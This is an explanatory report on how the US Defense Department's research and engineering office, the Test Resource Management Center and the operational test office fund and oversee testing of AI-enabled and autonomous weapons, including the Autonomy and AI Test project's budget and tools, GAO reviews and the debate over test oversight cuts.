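# How the Pentagon's research and engineering office funds and directs the testing of AI and autonomous systems

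## The offices that pay for and oversee military AI testing

The United States Department of Defense tests weapons and other equipment before it fields them widely. AI-enabled systems, which have at least one function that depends on an artificial intelligence (AI) component, go through the same testing system. Testers in the Army, Navy and Air Force run most of the tests, while several Pentagon offices pay for shared ranges and instruments, write the policy and check the results. Of these offices, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, or OUSD(R&E), has the largest role in testing during development. It contains the center that oversees the test ranges, the office that sets policy for developmental testing and, since August 2025, the department's main AI office.

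In September 2025, President Trump signed an executive order giving the Department of Defense the secondary title "Department of War", and its research and engineering office now calls itself OUSW(R&E), with a W for War. Formally renaming the department still requires an act of Congress, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

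### Developmental and operational testing

A small reconnaissance drone, for example, might use software that finds vehicles in its video and labels each one a tank, a truck or a civilian car.

Developmental testing happens while engineers are still designing the drone, to find faults before production or deployment. The contractor first runs the software on recorded footage whose contents are already known, and counts the vehicles the software missed and its false alarms. Government testers then fly the drone over parked vehicles on a range, at several heights, at noon and at dusk, with and without camouflage nets. If the software labels a fuel truck under a net as a bush, the engineers collect more images of that kind, retrain the software and test again.

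Operational testing checks whether the drone is useful in combat. Section 139 of title 10 of the US Code, in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Soldiers with ordinary training, from an ordinary unit, would fly the drone against an opposing force that hides its vehicles, moves them and jams the radio link. The drone is effective if the unit finds the tanks in time to act. It is suitable if the soldiers can keep it charged, repaired and flying. Software that labels parked vehicles almost perfectly can still fail this test, for instance by sending a tired operator more alerts than anyone could check.

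The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that only the government conducts operational tests and that it has traditionally done the first full one on a small, early production batch. That is late to discover a basic flaw, so department policy encourages "integrated testing", in which developmental and operational testers plan together and share data.

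AI assurance is broader than either kind of test. It means producing evidence that justifies confidence that an AI-enabled system will do what it should and avoid what it should not. Much of that evidence is test results, but it also includes records of the images used to train the drone's software and monitoring after the Army fields the drone. A score from a desert range shows how the drone performed against those vehicles in that light. Someone still has to argue that the score also applies in a snowy forest, or forbid the drone's use there.

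### Money for ranges and test tools

The Test Resource Management Center (TRMC) oversees the department's test ranges and pays for new test technology. Congress created it in a December 2002 law, and section 4173 of title 10 now sets out its duties (govinfo, *Title 10—Armed Forces*). Its director reports directly to the under secretary for research and engineering.

The most important ranges form the Major Range and Test Facility Base, a set of sites and resources that the secretary of defense designates. It includes the Army's site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The military services operate the sites, and AcqNotes, a reference website on defense purchasing, describes them as open to any user with a valid need. The TRMC has three kinds of power over them and over test resources generally.

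The TRMC has some money of its own. Its director administers the Central Test and Evaluation Investment Program and the department's science and technology program for testing, which includes the Autonomy and AI Test project. Neither program is meant to cover the whole cost of testing a particular weapon. AcqNotes' *Test and Evaluation Funding* explains that a weapon program often has to pay for equipment specific to one test from its own research budget. In the drone's case, the TRMC might pay to develop a simulator that many programs could use, while the drone's program manager would pay for the drone's test flights.

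The director also reviews proposed test budgets. Each military department, and each defense agency with test duties, must send its budget to the director before sending it to the Pentagon's comptroller. By January 31 of the year before the fiscal year a budget covers, the director tells the secretary of defense whether each budget is adequate and whether the budgets give balanced support to the department's thirty-year plan for test resources. The review does not allow the director to rewrite a budget. It is unclear whether an inadequate budget must still be reported to Congress. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) describes a duty to do so, and the text of section 4173 contains one, but an editorial note under the statute lists that duty among reporting requirements that ended in December 2021.

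Third, the director must review and approve a business case before a service may significantly expand, merge, cut back or close test facilities.

The TRMC's director can certify test budgets, but the under secretary, the director's superior, cannot certify research budgets. A law for fiscal year 2020 also removed the under secretary's authority to supervise how the department allocates research and engineering money. Officials told GAO that they must rely on persuasion when they want a service to invest differently. GAO suggested that Congress let the under secretary certify research budgets, but the Army, Navy and Air Force objected that this would cause delays, add work and reduce their autonomy.

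### Rules for testing, and who can enforce them

Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments (DTE&A), part of the research and engineering office, provides policy and guidance for developmental testing. Its staff and other test officials also oversee test plans and their execution. The office's own page, OUSW(R&E)'s *Developmental Test and Evaluation*, still shows that name and place in the hierarchy, and lists material on AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

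Policy requires a course of action, but guidance, which includes the office's guidebooks, is generally optional, as GAO notes. For example, if a guidebook recommends flying a drone at dusk, a program manager who is short of time can generally skip those flights without breaking a rule, unless a binding policy or an approved test plan also calls for them.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is outside this chain. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress reasons for any removal. Under section 139, the director is independent of the under secretaries for research and for acquisition, and may take views directly to the secretary of defense without anyone's approval. The director sets policy for operational testing, can place observers at any operational test, and can see all the department's relevant records, including data on simulations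 that the services propose to use as evidence. The director also sends an annual report to the secretary and Congress.

The director must also approve the operational test plans of major acquisition programs, which is a real check on programs such as fighter aircraft. A cheap drone or a piece of software may fall below the threshold for a major program, although section 139 lets the director designate other programs as major for the purposes of that section.

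The operational test office can only advise on spending and developmental testing. Its director makes recommendations on operational test budgets and facilities but does not control the services' spending. The law also forbids giving the director any responsibility for developmental testing beyond advice. This limit is awkward for learning systems, because engineers' early choices, such as which images to train on, largely determine what an operational test will find.

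How much the offices use these powers also depends on their staffing and the secretary's instructions. The secretary ordered staff cuts at the operational test office in May 2025, and in November 2025 told the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. The offices still have their statutory authority but may use it less.

The military services do most of the testing, each through its own organizations, which include the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Air Force Test Center and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. The services write test plans, issue policy for their own programs and carry out developmental and operational tests with the acquisition programs and contractors. They also propose their own test budgets, which gives them more influence over what gets tested than one would expect from the Pentagon's organization chart.

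### The department's AI office

The department's main AI office began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under the chief information officer. A December 2021 memo replaced that center with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which reported to the deputy secretary of defense. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the research and engineering office. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, read it as a sign that AI was no longer a priority. But Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting deputy head, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new arrangement let the office move faster.

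On November 13, 2026, the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name does not reflect a technical advance, and the department said that existing programs would continue. The office was still under the research and engineering office in May 2026. Later in November, Pentagon spokespersons did not give Vincent an updated account of how it is organized, so a change since May is hard to rule out.

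The office has funding and runs programs. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and battlefield information for commanders. The office also leads policy on data and AI across the department, under a division of roles from 2022. It has its own AI assurance tools, separate from those the TRMC funds. It does not have the statutory authority over weapons testing that the under secretary and the operational test office hold.

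As a result of its move, one under secretary is now responsible for speeding up the adoption of AI, funding shared tools to test it and overseeing its developmental testing. This change received little attention in the argument over demotion. Putting these duties under one official could make it easier to combine two sets of assurance tools, but it also leaves the operational test office as the only one of these Pentagon offices that is independent of the official promoting the technology.

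### "Trusted AI and autonomy" as a priority

A law for fiscal year 2021 required the under secretary to identify the technologies most critical to the National Defense Strategy and to name a senior official for each. In February 2022 the under secretary announced a list of fourteen "critical technology areas". It combined artificial intelligence and autonomy, which had been separate entries on an earlier list of priorities, under "Trusted AI and Autonomy".

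That entry no longer exists. On November 17, 2025, Under Secretary Emil Michael cut the list to six. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities* quotes his explanation that fourteen priorities "means no priorities at all". AI remains on the list as "Applied Artificial Intelligence", under Cameron Stanley, who also heads the Super Intelligence Office. OUSW(R&E)'s *Critical Technology Areas* describes the aim of this area as turning the department into an "AI-First" organization. The emphasis has moved from trust towards adoption, at least in the wording.

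How much this affects test funding is uncertain. Critical technology areas are stated priorities with roadmaps, but the designation does not itself provide funding. GAO found that, under the old list, the research and engineering office had not told the services how much to invest in each area.

### How to read the budget

A program element is a numbered line in the defense budget that the department may divide into projects. The program element "Test and Evaluation Science and Technology" includes Project 097, "Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Test". The program element also pays for test technology unrelated to AI, so its total is a poor measure of spending on AI testing.

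A project can take almost two years to go from proposal to funding. Research organizations propose projects, senior officials review the proposals, the president sends Congress a funding request, and Congress passes an appropriation that the president signs. Defense officials have complained to GAO that this process is too slow for technology that changes quickly.

Congress may also appropriate more for a budget line than the president requested, usually for a stated purpose. The next year's request need not include this increase, called a congressional add, so a project can grow and then shrink without any change in the Pentagon's plans.

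It matters which budget figure one quotes. Suppose the president requests $10 for a project and Congress adds $4, making the enacted amount $14. During the year the department moves $1 to another purpose and signs contracts for $12 of the remaining $13. Payments that year could be lower still, because contractors may not send their bills until later. Budget documents normally print a past-year figure beside the current year's amount and the new request. The past-year figure is the closest of the three to actual spending, but it generally reflects the money available after transfers ($13 here), not the payments.

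## The Autonomy and AI Test project and its budget

In fiscal 2019, Congress gave the operational test office $150 million to modernize the department's test equipment and ranges. The office planned the spending with the TRMC, and the fiscal 2019 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists the amounts. Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, received $55 million. Directed energy (lasers and microwave weapons) received $50 million, and software for analyzing large sets of test data received $25 million. That left $10 million for AI and machine learning and another $10 million for autonomy, robotics and cyberspace.

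The $10 million AI share was meant for tools that stress "data fusion" algorithms, which combine readings from several sensors into one picture. A year later, that money had gone to directed energy and data analytics, whose shares rose to $57 million and $28 million. The fiscal 2020 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* attributes the change to limited options for developing effective tools for testing data fusion. The fund kept its $10 million for autonomy, but that money paid for software that imitates hackers attacking a network, which uses autonomy to test other systems. After the change, none of the fund's listed purposes was to test AI itself.

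### Funding for the project, 2022 to 2024

Project 097, the Autonomy and AI Test project, was a separate and steadier source of money. It had received a total of $74.6 million through fiscal 2021. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023), which supported the fiscal 2024 request, gives the project's later figures and the department's plans at that time. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the shares are calculated from them.

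| Fiscal year | Project 097 | Whole program element | Project's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21.0 | 463.1 | 5% |
| 2023 | 99.0 | 972.4 | 10% |
| 2024 (request) | 47.4 | 345.4 | 14% |
| 2025 (planned in 2023) | 41.0 | 302.1 | 14% |
| 2026 (planned in 2023) | 43.8 | 245.9 | 18% |
| 2027 (planned in 2023) | 44.3 | 250.2 | 18% |

Almost all of the increase in 2023 came from Congress, which added $76.25 million of the project's $99.0 million. Regular funding was $22.7 million, barely more than the year before. Congress added $657.6 million to the whole program element that year, including $298.5 million for electronic warfare, the largest part, and $188.7 million for hypersonic testing. Without any of these additions, the project's share of the program element's funding would have been about 7%.

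The project's share of the program element then rose to 14% in the 2024 request. The project would lose more than half its money, but the rest of the program element would shrink even faster. The request was still double the regular funding alone. The budget justification attributes this increase to cybersecurity and information technology for AI assurance, and elsewhere mentions a need for high-performance computing to test AI.

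Other projects in the program element also mention AI, but often as a tool for testing something else. Project 096, for example, supplied the Army with machine-learning software that checks artillery test data at the end of each test day. Checking used to take several days, and testers often noticed problems too late and had to repeat tests. Because such work does not test AI-enabled systems, Project 097 is a better guide to AI test spending than a search for the word "AI" in the budget.

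### The larger test budget after 2025

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (April 2026) lists the amount for each program element in the research budget. The four lines most directly related to the research and engineering office's test work all cover weapons testing in general. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Budget line | 2025 actual | 2026 regular | 2026 Public Law 119-21 | 2026 total | 2027 request |
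|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and Evaluation Science and Technology | 304.6 | 961.1 | 713.0 | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| Central Test and Evaluation Investment Development | 803.8 | 807.5 | 0 | 807.5 | 1,153.8 |
| Joint Mission Environment Test Capability | 192.3 | 189.7 | 250.0 | 439.7 | 234.7 |
| Development Test and Evaluation | 36.2 | 37.0 | 0 | 37.0 | 35.1 |

The first line contains Project 097. The second funds the work of turning new test technology into equipment that ranges can use, and the third funds networks that connect test sites so they can run tests together. The R-1 gives only a title for the fourth, but the title matches the work of the developmental test office.

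Public Law 119-21, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, provided defense money outside the annual appropriations acts. The Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* puts the department's share at $152.3 billion, which the department can commit to contracts until September 30, 2029. The 2026 totals in the table may therefore pay for several years of work. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the law came with no statement tying its provisions to budget lines. The $713.0 million and $250.0 million figures come from the department's spending plan for the law.

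This makes the third line's funding look more erratic than it is. The 2027 request is about half the 2026 total but 24% above the regular funding for 2026.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists a request of $89.6 million for the whole program element for fiscal 2018. The first line's 2025 figure was still close to the plan from 2023, but its 2027 request is more than twelve times the 2025 figure and about fifteen times what the department had planned for 2027.

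This rise should not be credited to AI. The department's regular request for 2026 was already $1,095.8 million before Congress changed it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's table of the changes lists $266.6 million in increases for named purposes. All but $4 million of that was for items that mention hypersonics, including $203.6 million to speed up hypersonic flight tests, and none of the items mentions AI. Congress then cut $400 million from the program element without specifying which projects should lose it, so the AI project may have lost money too. The increases to the second line in the table were also mostly for hypersonics, and none mentions AI.

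Neither the committee's table nor the R-1 gives Project 097's amounts for 2025 to 2027 or a reason for the jump. The program element's own justification would normally include both. It would belong in the research volume for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which is listed in the Joint Staff's *Budget Estimates FY 2027*. The project's 2027 amount could vary widely depending on its share of the program element. It would be about $530 million if the project kept its 14% share from the 2024 request, but about 1% of the program element if funding stayed at the $44.3 million planned in 2023.

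Funding for building autonomous systems is growing faster still. The R-1 line for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group rises from $225.9 million in 2026 to a requested $54.6 billion in 2027. Of that, $53.6 billion would be mandatory funding, which comes from outside the annual appropriations acts. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists drones and AI among the priorities for which the department sought such funding. If Congress refused all the mandatory funding, the group's remaining $1.0 billion would still be more than twenty times the amount planned in 2023 for Project 097. The group may spend some of its budget on its own testing, which the R-1 does not show separately.

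The operational test office's appropriation, which covers weapons of every kind, would fall from $336.1 million in 2026 to $112.4 million in the 2027 request. The R-1 includes no explanation for the decrease, and some of the work may have moved to other lines. The developmental testing line would also decline slightly. Overall, the request would put much more money into test technology and facilities and less into the offices that guide and check the tests.

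All the 2027 figures are requests. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed them, Congress had passed neither the defense authorization act nor the defense appropriations act for that year.

### What the project built

The March 2023 justification describes six kinds of tools that the project had developed or started by fiscal 2022. It gives the purpose of each in a few sentences but not the algorithms.

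One tool helps testers choose which conditions to test. If wind, light, closing speed, sensor noise and radio delay can each take ten values, there are 100,000 combinations, far more than anyone can fly. The tool uses optimization algorithms to find the combinations where a small change in conditions makes the difference between success and failure.

If only one condition varies, the search could be simple. Suppose a simulated drone lands safely in a 10-knot crosswind and crashes in a 30-knot one. The next run uses 20 knots. If the drone lands, the edge is between 20 and 30, and the following run uses 25. Each run halves the gap, so five runs narrow it from 20 knots to less than one. When several conditions vary together, the edge is a surface instead of a point, and finding it takes more runs and a more sophisticated search method.

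The project distinguished the performance edge, where a system begins to fail its mission, from the safety edge, where it becomes unsafe. A drone that turns back in strong wind has failed its mission but is still safe. Knowing both edges lets testers use their few live flights where the outcome is most in doubt. Because the method relies on a simulator, it will misplace the edges if the simulated wind is smoother than real wind. The project had completed this tool for finding the edges for air, ground, surface and undersea systems.

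In robustness testing, testers typically feed a program inputs that its designers did not expect, such as a missing position reading, a negative altitude or two messages in the wrong order, and watch for crashes and unsafe commands. This can reveal faults that realistic missions miss, because a drone might fly hundreds of them without receiving the bad reading that makes it dive. The project's software searches for such faults deep inside the programs that control uncrewed aircraft, before a live test puts people or equipment at risk. A fault that appears only under an absurd input may never matter in service, so someone still has to judge which faults to fix.

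Simulation can be slow, especially if the autonomy software runs only at normal speed. The project therefore began work on machine-learned copies of autonomy programs. In outline, engineers record what the original program does in many situations, then train a second program to respond the same way. The copy can run faster than real time, and testers can run many copies at once. For example, one program running at normal speed can complete six simulated runs of a ten-minute mission in an hour, while fifty copies, each running twenty times faster, could complete 6,000.

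The same technique can imitate a person, such as a pilot or a radar operator, to make a simulation more realistic. But the copy will probably be least accurate in rare situations, which are often the ones testers care about most, because the recordings contain few examples of them. If a copy fails, testers can repeat the run on the original program to see whether the fault is real, but nothing alerts them when the copy succeeds where the original would fail.

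For image recognition, the project developed software that detects brittleness, which it defines as inconsistent identification of things in the camera's view. If the reconnaissance drone's software labels the same parked vehicle a truck in one video frame, a bush in the next and a truck again in the third, at least one label is wrong. A tool can detect the change without a person first labeling every frame, then select the images for closer testing or for retraining the drone's software. This approach would miss a truck that is labeled a bush in every frame. Engineers who retrain the software on the selected images need new images to test whether the retraining worked.

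The fifth tool builds fault trees. A fault tree starts with an accident, such as a drone entering airspace where it must not fly, and works backward through the failures that could cause it, alone or together. Suppose the drone enters the airspace if its satellite navigation and its backup both fail, or if its route planner makes an error. Suppose also that on one flight the satellite navigation has a 1% chance of failing, the backup has a 2% chance, and the planner has a 0.1% chance of making an error. If the failures are independent, both navigation systems fail with a probability of 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%. The total risk is about 0.12%, most of it from the planner, so an engineer should look there first.

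Engineers have usually drawn these trees by hand, but the project's software builds them from data on a system's functions and how they connect. According to the justification, the software will produce results "more comprehensively and thoroughly than humanly possible", but the document gives no comparison to support this strong claim. A larger tree can still leave out a fault if the design data do not describe the function where it occurs.

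The last tool is for systems that keep learning after the military fields them. It advises testers when this learning has changed a system so much that their earlier validation no longer holds. It can also help decide whether a system trained in one setting, such as a city, is valid in another, such as a desert.

Either way, someone has to decide how much change is too much, and the justification doesn't specify a limit. A strict limit would take many systems out of service that still work well, but loosening it would leave some in service that don't.

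Besides these tools, the project was paying for Assured DevSecOps of Autonomous Systems. "DevSecOps" means handling software development, security and operation as one continuous process. The effort covers testing from the first mission analysis through use in the field, and it responds to gaps that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, had identified. For 2023 the project planned to generate artificial images for training AI and to collect and label data automatically during live tests. For 2024 it planned to start work on measures of trust in AI-based systems and of how well people and machines work together. None of the tools or plans is described as a replacement for the data-fusion tools dropped in 2020.

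### AI hubs and the handover to the services

Congress added $76.25 million for 2023 to start "AI hubs" and to simulate autonomous systems in every domain, from undersea to space. The budget justification does not define an AI hub or give a location for one. The 2024 plan included high-performance computers to support the hubs, which suggests that they are shared computing facilities where testers from different programs can run AI tests. The department was still starting the hubs when it wrote the justification, so the 2023 funding is not evidence that any were working by then.

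Several of the tools went to the military services for further development. The Navy led an effort called Autonomy, Integration, and Teaming, and the Army led the Autonomous Systems Test Capability. Both efforts belonged to the Central Test and Evaluation Investment Program, which has its own budget line. Project 097's budget therefore understates what the department spends on AI test tools, because funding for a tool may start there and continue in another line.

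Both efforts built on the robustness testing and the search for test conditions. The Navy planned to demonstrate its version on collision-avoidance software for the Triton, a large surveillance drone. The project's robustness technology was also part of the basis for Guardian, a ground-based system that detects other aircraft so that drones can avoid them. Guardian was meant to let drones gain certification for use during live tests.

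These handovers show that Navy and Army programs considered the tools worth developing further, but not how well the tools work. The justification gives no measured detection rates for any of them. In a convincing trial, evaluators might plant 100 known faults in an autonomy program, count how many the tool finds and how many false alarms it raises, and compare the results with those of experienced testers searching the same program by hand.

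The justification does report such a result for another project in the same program element. Project 096 improved computer models of enemy submarines for testing the Navy's MK 48 torpedo. The operational test office and the Navy's operational testers validated the models, and the Navy saved more than $150 million because it needed fewer live torpedo runs.

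## What auditors, testers and Congress have found

Between December 2025 and June 2026, GAO published three reviews that concern the research and engineering office or the operational test office. Two cover weapons testing in general and one covers the department's investment in new technology, but none examines AI testing in particular. The evidence on AI comes from the operational test office's lists of missing test resources and from a 2023 study of the Air Force.

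### Test policies and commercial practice

In its December 2025 review, GAO compared the department's test policies with four practices of leading companies that build products combining hardware and software. Testers at these companies help plan a product from the start, test each new, improved version, and collect user feedback throughout development. They also use digital twins, which are virtual copies continually updated with data from the real product.

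GAO compared only policies, not guidance, so its review did not cover the developmental test office's guidebooks. It visited a test organization in each military department and read documents from eight weapons programs, including the F-35 fighter and the Ford-class aircraft carrier. The eight programs are examples, not a representative sample, and GAO did not select them for their use of AI.

The four practices appeared mostly in the rules for software programs and urgent purchases. They were largely missing from the rules for major weapons and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding. Those two routes account for most weapons spending. For example, developmental test policy requires software programs to plan repeated rounds of testing, but other programs must do so only for cybersecurity. The rules for the reconnaissance drone's software could therefore depend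 on whether the Army buys it as a software program or as part of a major weapon.

Officials from nearly half the programs told GAO that they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the system. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from the contractor then sometimes took an extra year of negotiation. The same delay could be worse for a learning system, because testers can't be sure that their test images are new to the drone's software unless they can see the images that trained it.

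GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

| Who would have to act | Recommendations | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering office and operational test office | 3 | Partly agreed with all three |
| Air Force | 3 | Agreed, but called existing policy sufficient for much of two |
| Army | 3 | Agreed |
| Navy | 3 | Partly agreed with two, rejected one |
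| Acquisition and sustainment office | 1 | Agreed |

The Navy rejected a requirement for user agreements, which set out how a program will get continuing feedback from the people who will operate a system. It pointed to a policy that already tells programs to work with fleet operators. GAO replied that choosing test conditions with operators is not the same as collecting their feedback throughout testing.

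The department accepted that testers should help write acquisition strategies, but said that test policy cannot require this and that acquisition policy must change first. The Navy also wants to wait for that change. The acquisition and sustainment office agreed to make the change, but the department had also agreed to related GAO recommendations in 2022 and had not carried them out by February 2025.

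The department asked GAO to estimate what its recommendations would cost and save, and GAO did not. The department's objection has some merit, because GAO showed that the policies differ from company practice but did not show how much time a weapons program would save by doing what the companies do.

The research and engineering office had already drafted a new developmental test policy that would involve testers in acquisition strategies and contracts and extend testing throughout a system's life. The draft reflects the office's 2023 white paper, *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum*. GAO found that the paper's approach was not in policy or general use. Lifelong testing would suit AI-enabled systems well because engineers may retrain them many times after fielding.

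On November 7, 2025, months after GAO sent its draft to the department, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up acquisition. He ordered the department to modernize test infrastructure, adopt an adaptable approach to testing, streamline test requirements and reduce test oversight. GAO did not assess these changes, although it noted that they resemble several of the company practices. Better infrastructure and more adaptable testing fit GAO's advice, but GAO did not recommend reducing oversight.

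### An incomplete view of the services' technology

In February 2026, GAO reported on how the research and engineering office manages technology investment. The review is relevant to how well the office can foresee which technologies will need new tests, though it did not assess AI testing.

An official in the office estimated that its data collection captures only about 70% to 80% of the military departments' current technology projects. The figure is not a GAO measurement, and it covers all technology, not just AI and autonomous systems.

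Officials disagreed about the cause, though all of their explanations could be true. Those in the research and engineering office said the services can be slow to respond, label their data inconsistently and do not seem to have a full view of their own projects. Air Force officials said the office receives more data than it has the resources to analyze. Navy officials said the number of requests makes it hard to answer on time.

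The office also sees the services' research budgets late. Its officials said they generally get less than two weeks to review them and see only the top-line figures. They could do little, for instance, to combine the services' separate investments in alternative positioning and navigation technology, even though members of Congress were interested in doing so.

The office has begun a pilot program that extracts investment data directly from the services' budget submissions. One unsolved problem is how to classify a project that belongs to two or more technology areas. That is likely to matter for AI, which is often one component of a drone, a radar or a command system.

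GAO also examined the roadmaps for the department's fourteen critical technology areas at the time. Eight gave detailed information on infrastructure, in which GAO included testing capabilities, and only three covered the workforce in detail. The department agreed to issue guidance on what roadmaps should contain, tell the services each year how much investment each area needs, and have the services align their technology strategies with the department's. These steps should give the office better information, but not the power to certify research budgets.

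### Staff cuts at the operational test office

GAO's June 2026 review covered the operational test office's oversight of weapons in general. In May 2025, Hegseth had ordered the office to eliminate work that the law did not require or that other offices duplicated. Military Times, citing GAO's briefing, reported that he ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The office had 45 positions by September 2025.

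The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since fiscal 2021. The staff cuts do not explain all of the drop. Some programs had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with fewer programs, the number per civilian position rose from about two to almost four. This ratio is rough because the positions include administrative staff.

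The officers who assess individual programs told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The officers said the cuts increase the risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They have an interest in the size of their office, but the staffing figures support their account of the workload. GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the office had missed because of the cuts.

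As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programs, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. The officers worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The office could also overlook AI-enabled systems that the services buy this way, but GAO did not count them.

The office also closed two directorates. One handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, so its closure may affect AI more than the other cuts. New units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office.

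GAO made no formal recommendations and the department gave only technical comments, so there is no public reply to the findings. GAO raised questions for Congress, including whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programs and whether the department needs its own repository for test data, which a contractor now manages. Congress had separately ordered the office to report, within 60 days of the fiscal 2026 appropriations act, on the effects of its reorganization. The office had not done so by May 2026.

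### What testers lack for AI and autonomy

The annual reports of the operational test office (DOT&E) list the equipment, ranges and skills that testers need. The fiscal 2022 list has a section on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The fiscal 2025 list has no such section, and its requests for AI and autonomy appear under other headings.

| Need | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Large sets of input and output data, with secure storage and processing | Better data systems for testing in general |
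| Software tools | Tools to load, build and test AI models | No request specific to AI |
| Computing and networks | High-performance computing and fast links between test sites | Links between ranges for testing in general |
| Simulation | Environments that mix real and simulated forces, with enough varied scenarios | Synthetic ranges that can run an autonomous system's actual hardware or software |
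| Ranges | Control and safety systems updated for AI and autonomy | Safe areas, radio spectrum and instruments for groups of uncrewed systems |
| Staff | More specialists for testing in general, with AI among the causes of demand | Software and data skills to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems |

The request for synthetic ranges suggests that the department still has gaps to fill, because the Autonomy and AI Test project had been developing simulation tools since at least fiscal 2022. The missing section is not evidence that the gaps have been filled, since the fiscal 2025 list is much shorter overall and neither list gives a cost for the AI needs or tracks which ones the department has met. The newer list is more specific about staffing. It includes a request for people who can analyze data from AI-enabled systems, and the office plans to study the gaps in expertise that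 recent workforce cuts have left.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which examined AI testing in the Air Force and Space Force, described problems that new equipment alone would not have solved. It found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for acquiring, testing and maintaining AI. It also found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI. Traditionally, an aircraft passes developmental testing, moves to operational testing and goes back if it fails, but engineers keep retraining an AI model as conditions change, so the two phases run together.

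Commercial tools could only partly help. One contractor on Project Maven, a military AI program, cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours. But the techniques the committee reviewed mostly measured the accuracy of image-recognition models in isolation. A model could score well and still fail in a drone whose camera shakes or whose display confuses the operator.

Many commercial products for monitoring and retraining models are also designed for a constant, fast cloud connection, which a unit in combat may not have. The committee therefore wanted aircraft and sensors to record data in a form engineers could use for retraining. Designers have to plan for this early, which is another reason to involve testers before the contract is signed.

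An operational test official told the committee that the department was "not where we need to be" even on machine learning. The official also asked how much testing is enough for a system that learns, which the committee considered a critical question. The operational test office had an outline for testing AI, but two years before the staff cuts, the committee judged that the office lacked the resources and expertise to put the outline into practice across the department.

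The study found that the operational test office had not yet published formal, department-wide guidance on testing AI. The department has since issued more guidance, so the study is partly out of date.

### Faster testing and independent oversight

The first argument for lighter testing is that weapons already take too long to reach soldiers. Major weapons programs expect to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability. Software that recognizes vehicles would be badly out of date by then, and soldiers would have spent those years without it. Hegseth told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

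GAO's account of the delays weakens the case for cutting testers. According to GAO, programs often start with unrealistic assumptions about cost, schedule and performance, and tests then reveal the problems. If a drone can't tell a fuel truck from a bush, canceling the test saves time at first but leaves the fault for soldiers to discover.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts at the operational test office "reckless and damaging". Independent testing matters because program managers have reasons to put off bad news. Navy test officials told GAO that many programs delay testing while they deal with other problems, and that managers currently have little incentive to approach testers early. An independent report is also useful when the department fields a flawed weapon anyway. For example, if testers have recorded that a drone fails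 in snow, a unit can avoid using it there.

Testing can be faster without being less independent, though involving testers early and repeating tests would probably take more of their time, at least at first. How much testing should come before fielding also depends on the system. It may be sensible to field a cheap, unarmed drone early and learn from its failures, but a rare error in a weapon that selects targets could kill people before anyone notices a pattern.

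For AI systems whose failure could endanger people or a mission, the National Academies committee and the operational test office favored a short operational test, possibly in a realistic simulation, before fielding a substantial update. Later updates would usually need less testing than early ones. This seems the most practical way to handle frequent retraining, but it requires trustworthy simulators and skilled staff, both of which are on the fiscal 2025 list of shortfalls.

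### The fiscal 2027 defense bills

The House version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (H.R. 8800), the annual bill that sets defense policy and authorizes spending, includes regional test hubs, an update of policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and a repository for information on test facilities. Only the policy update is specifically about AI and autonomy. The repository would cover facilities, so it would not settle GAO's question about who should hold test data.

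The Senate version, S. 4784, would limit funds for the TRMC's containerized instrumentation, presumably test equipment built into containers so it can move between ranges. Such limits often withhold money until a department meets a condition, so the provision does not necessarily mean senators oppose the equipment.

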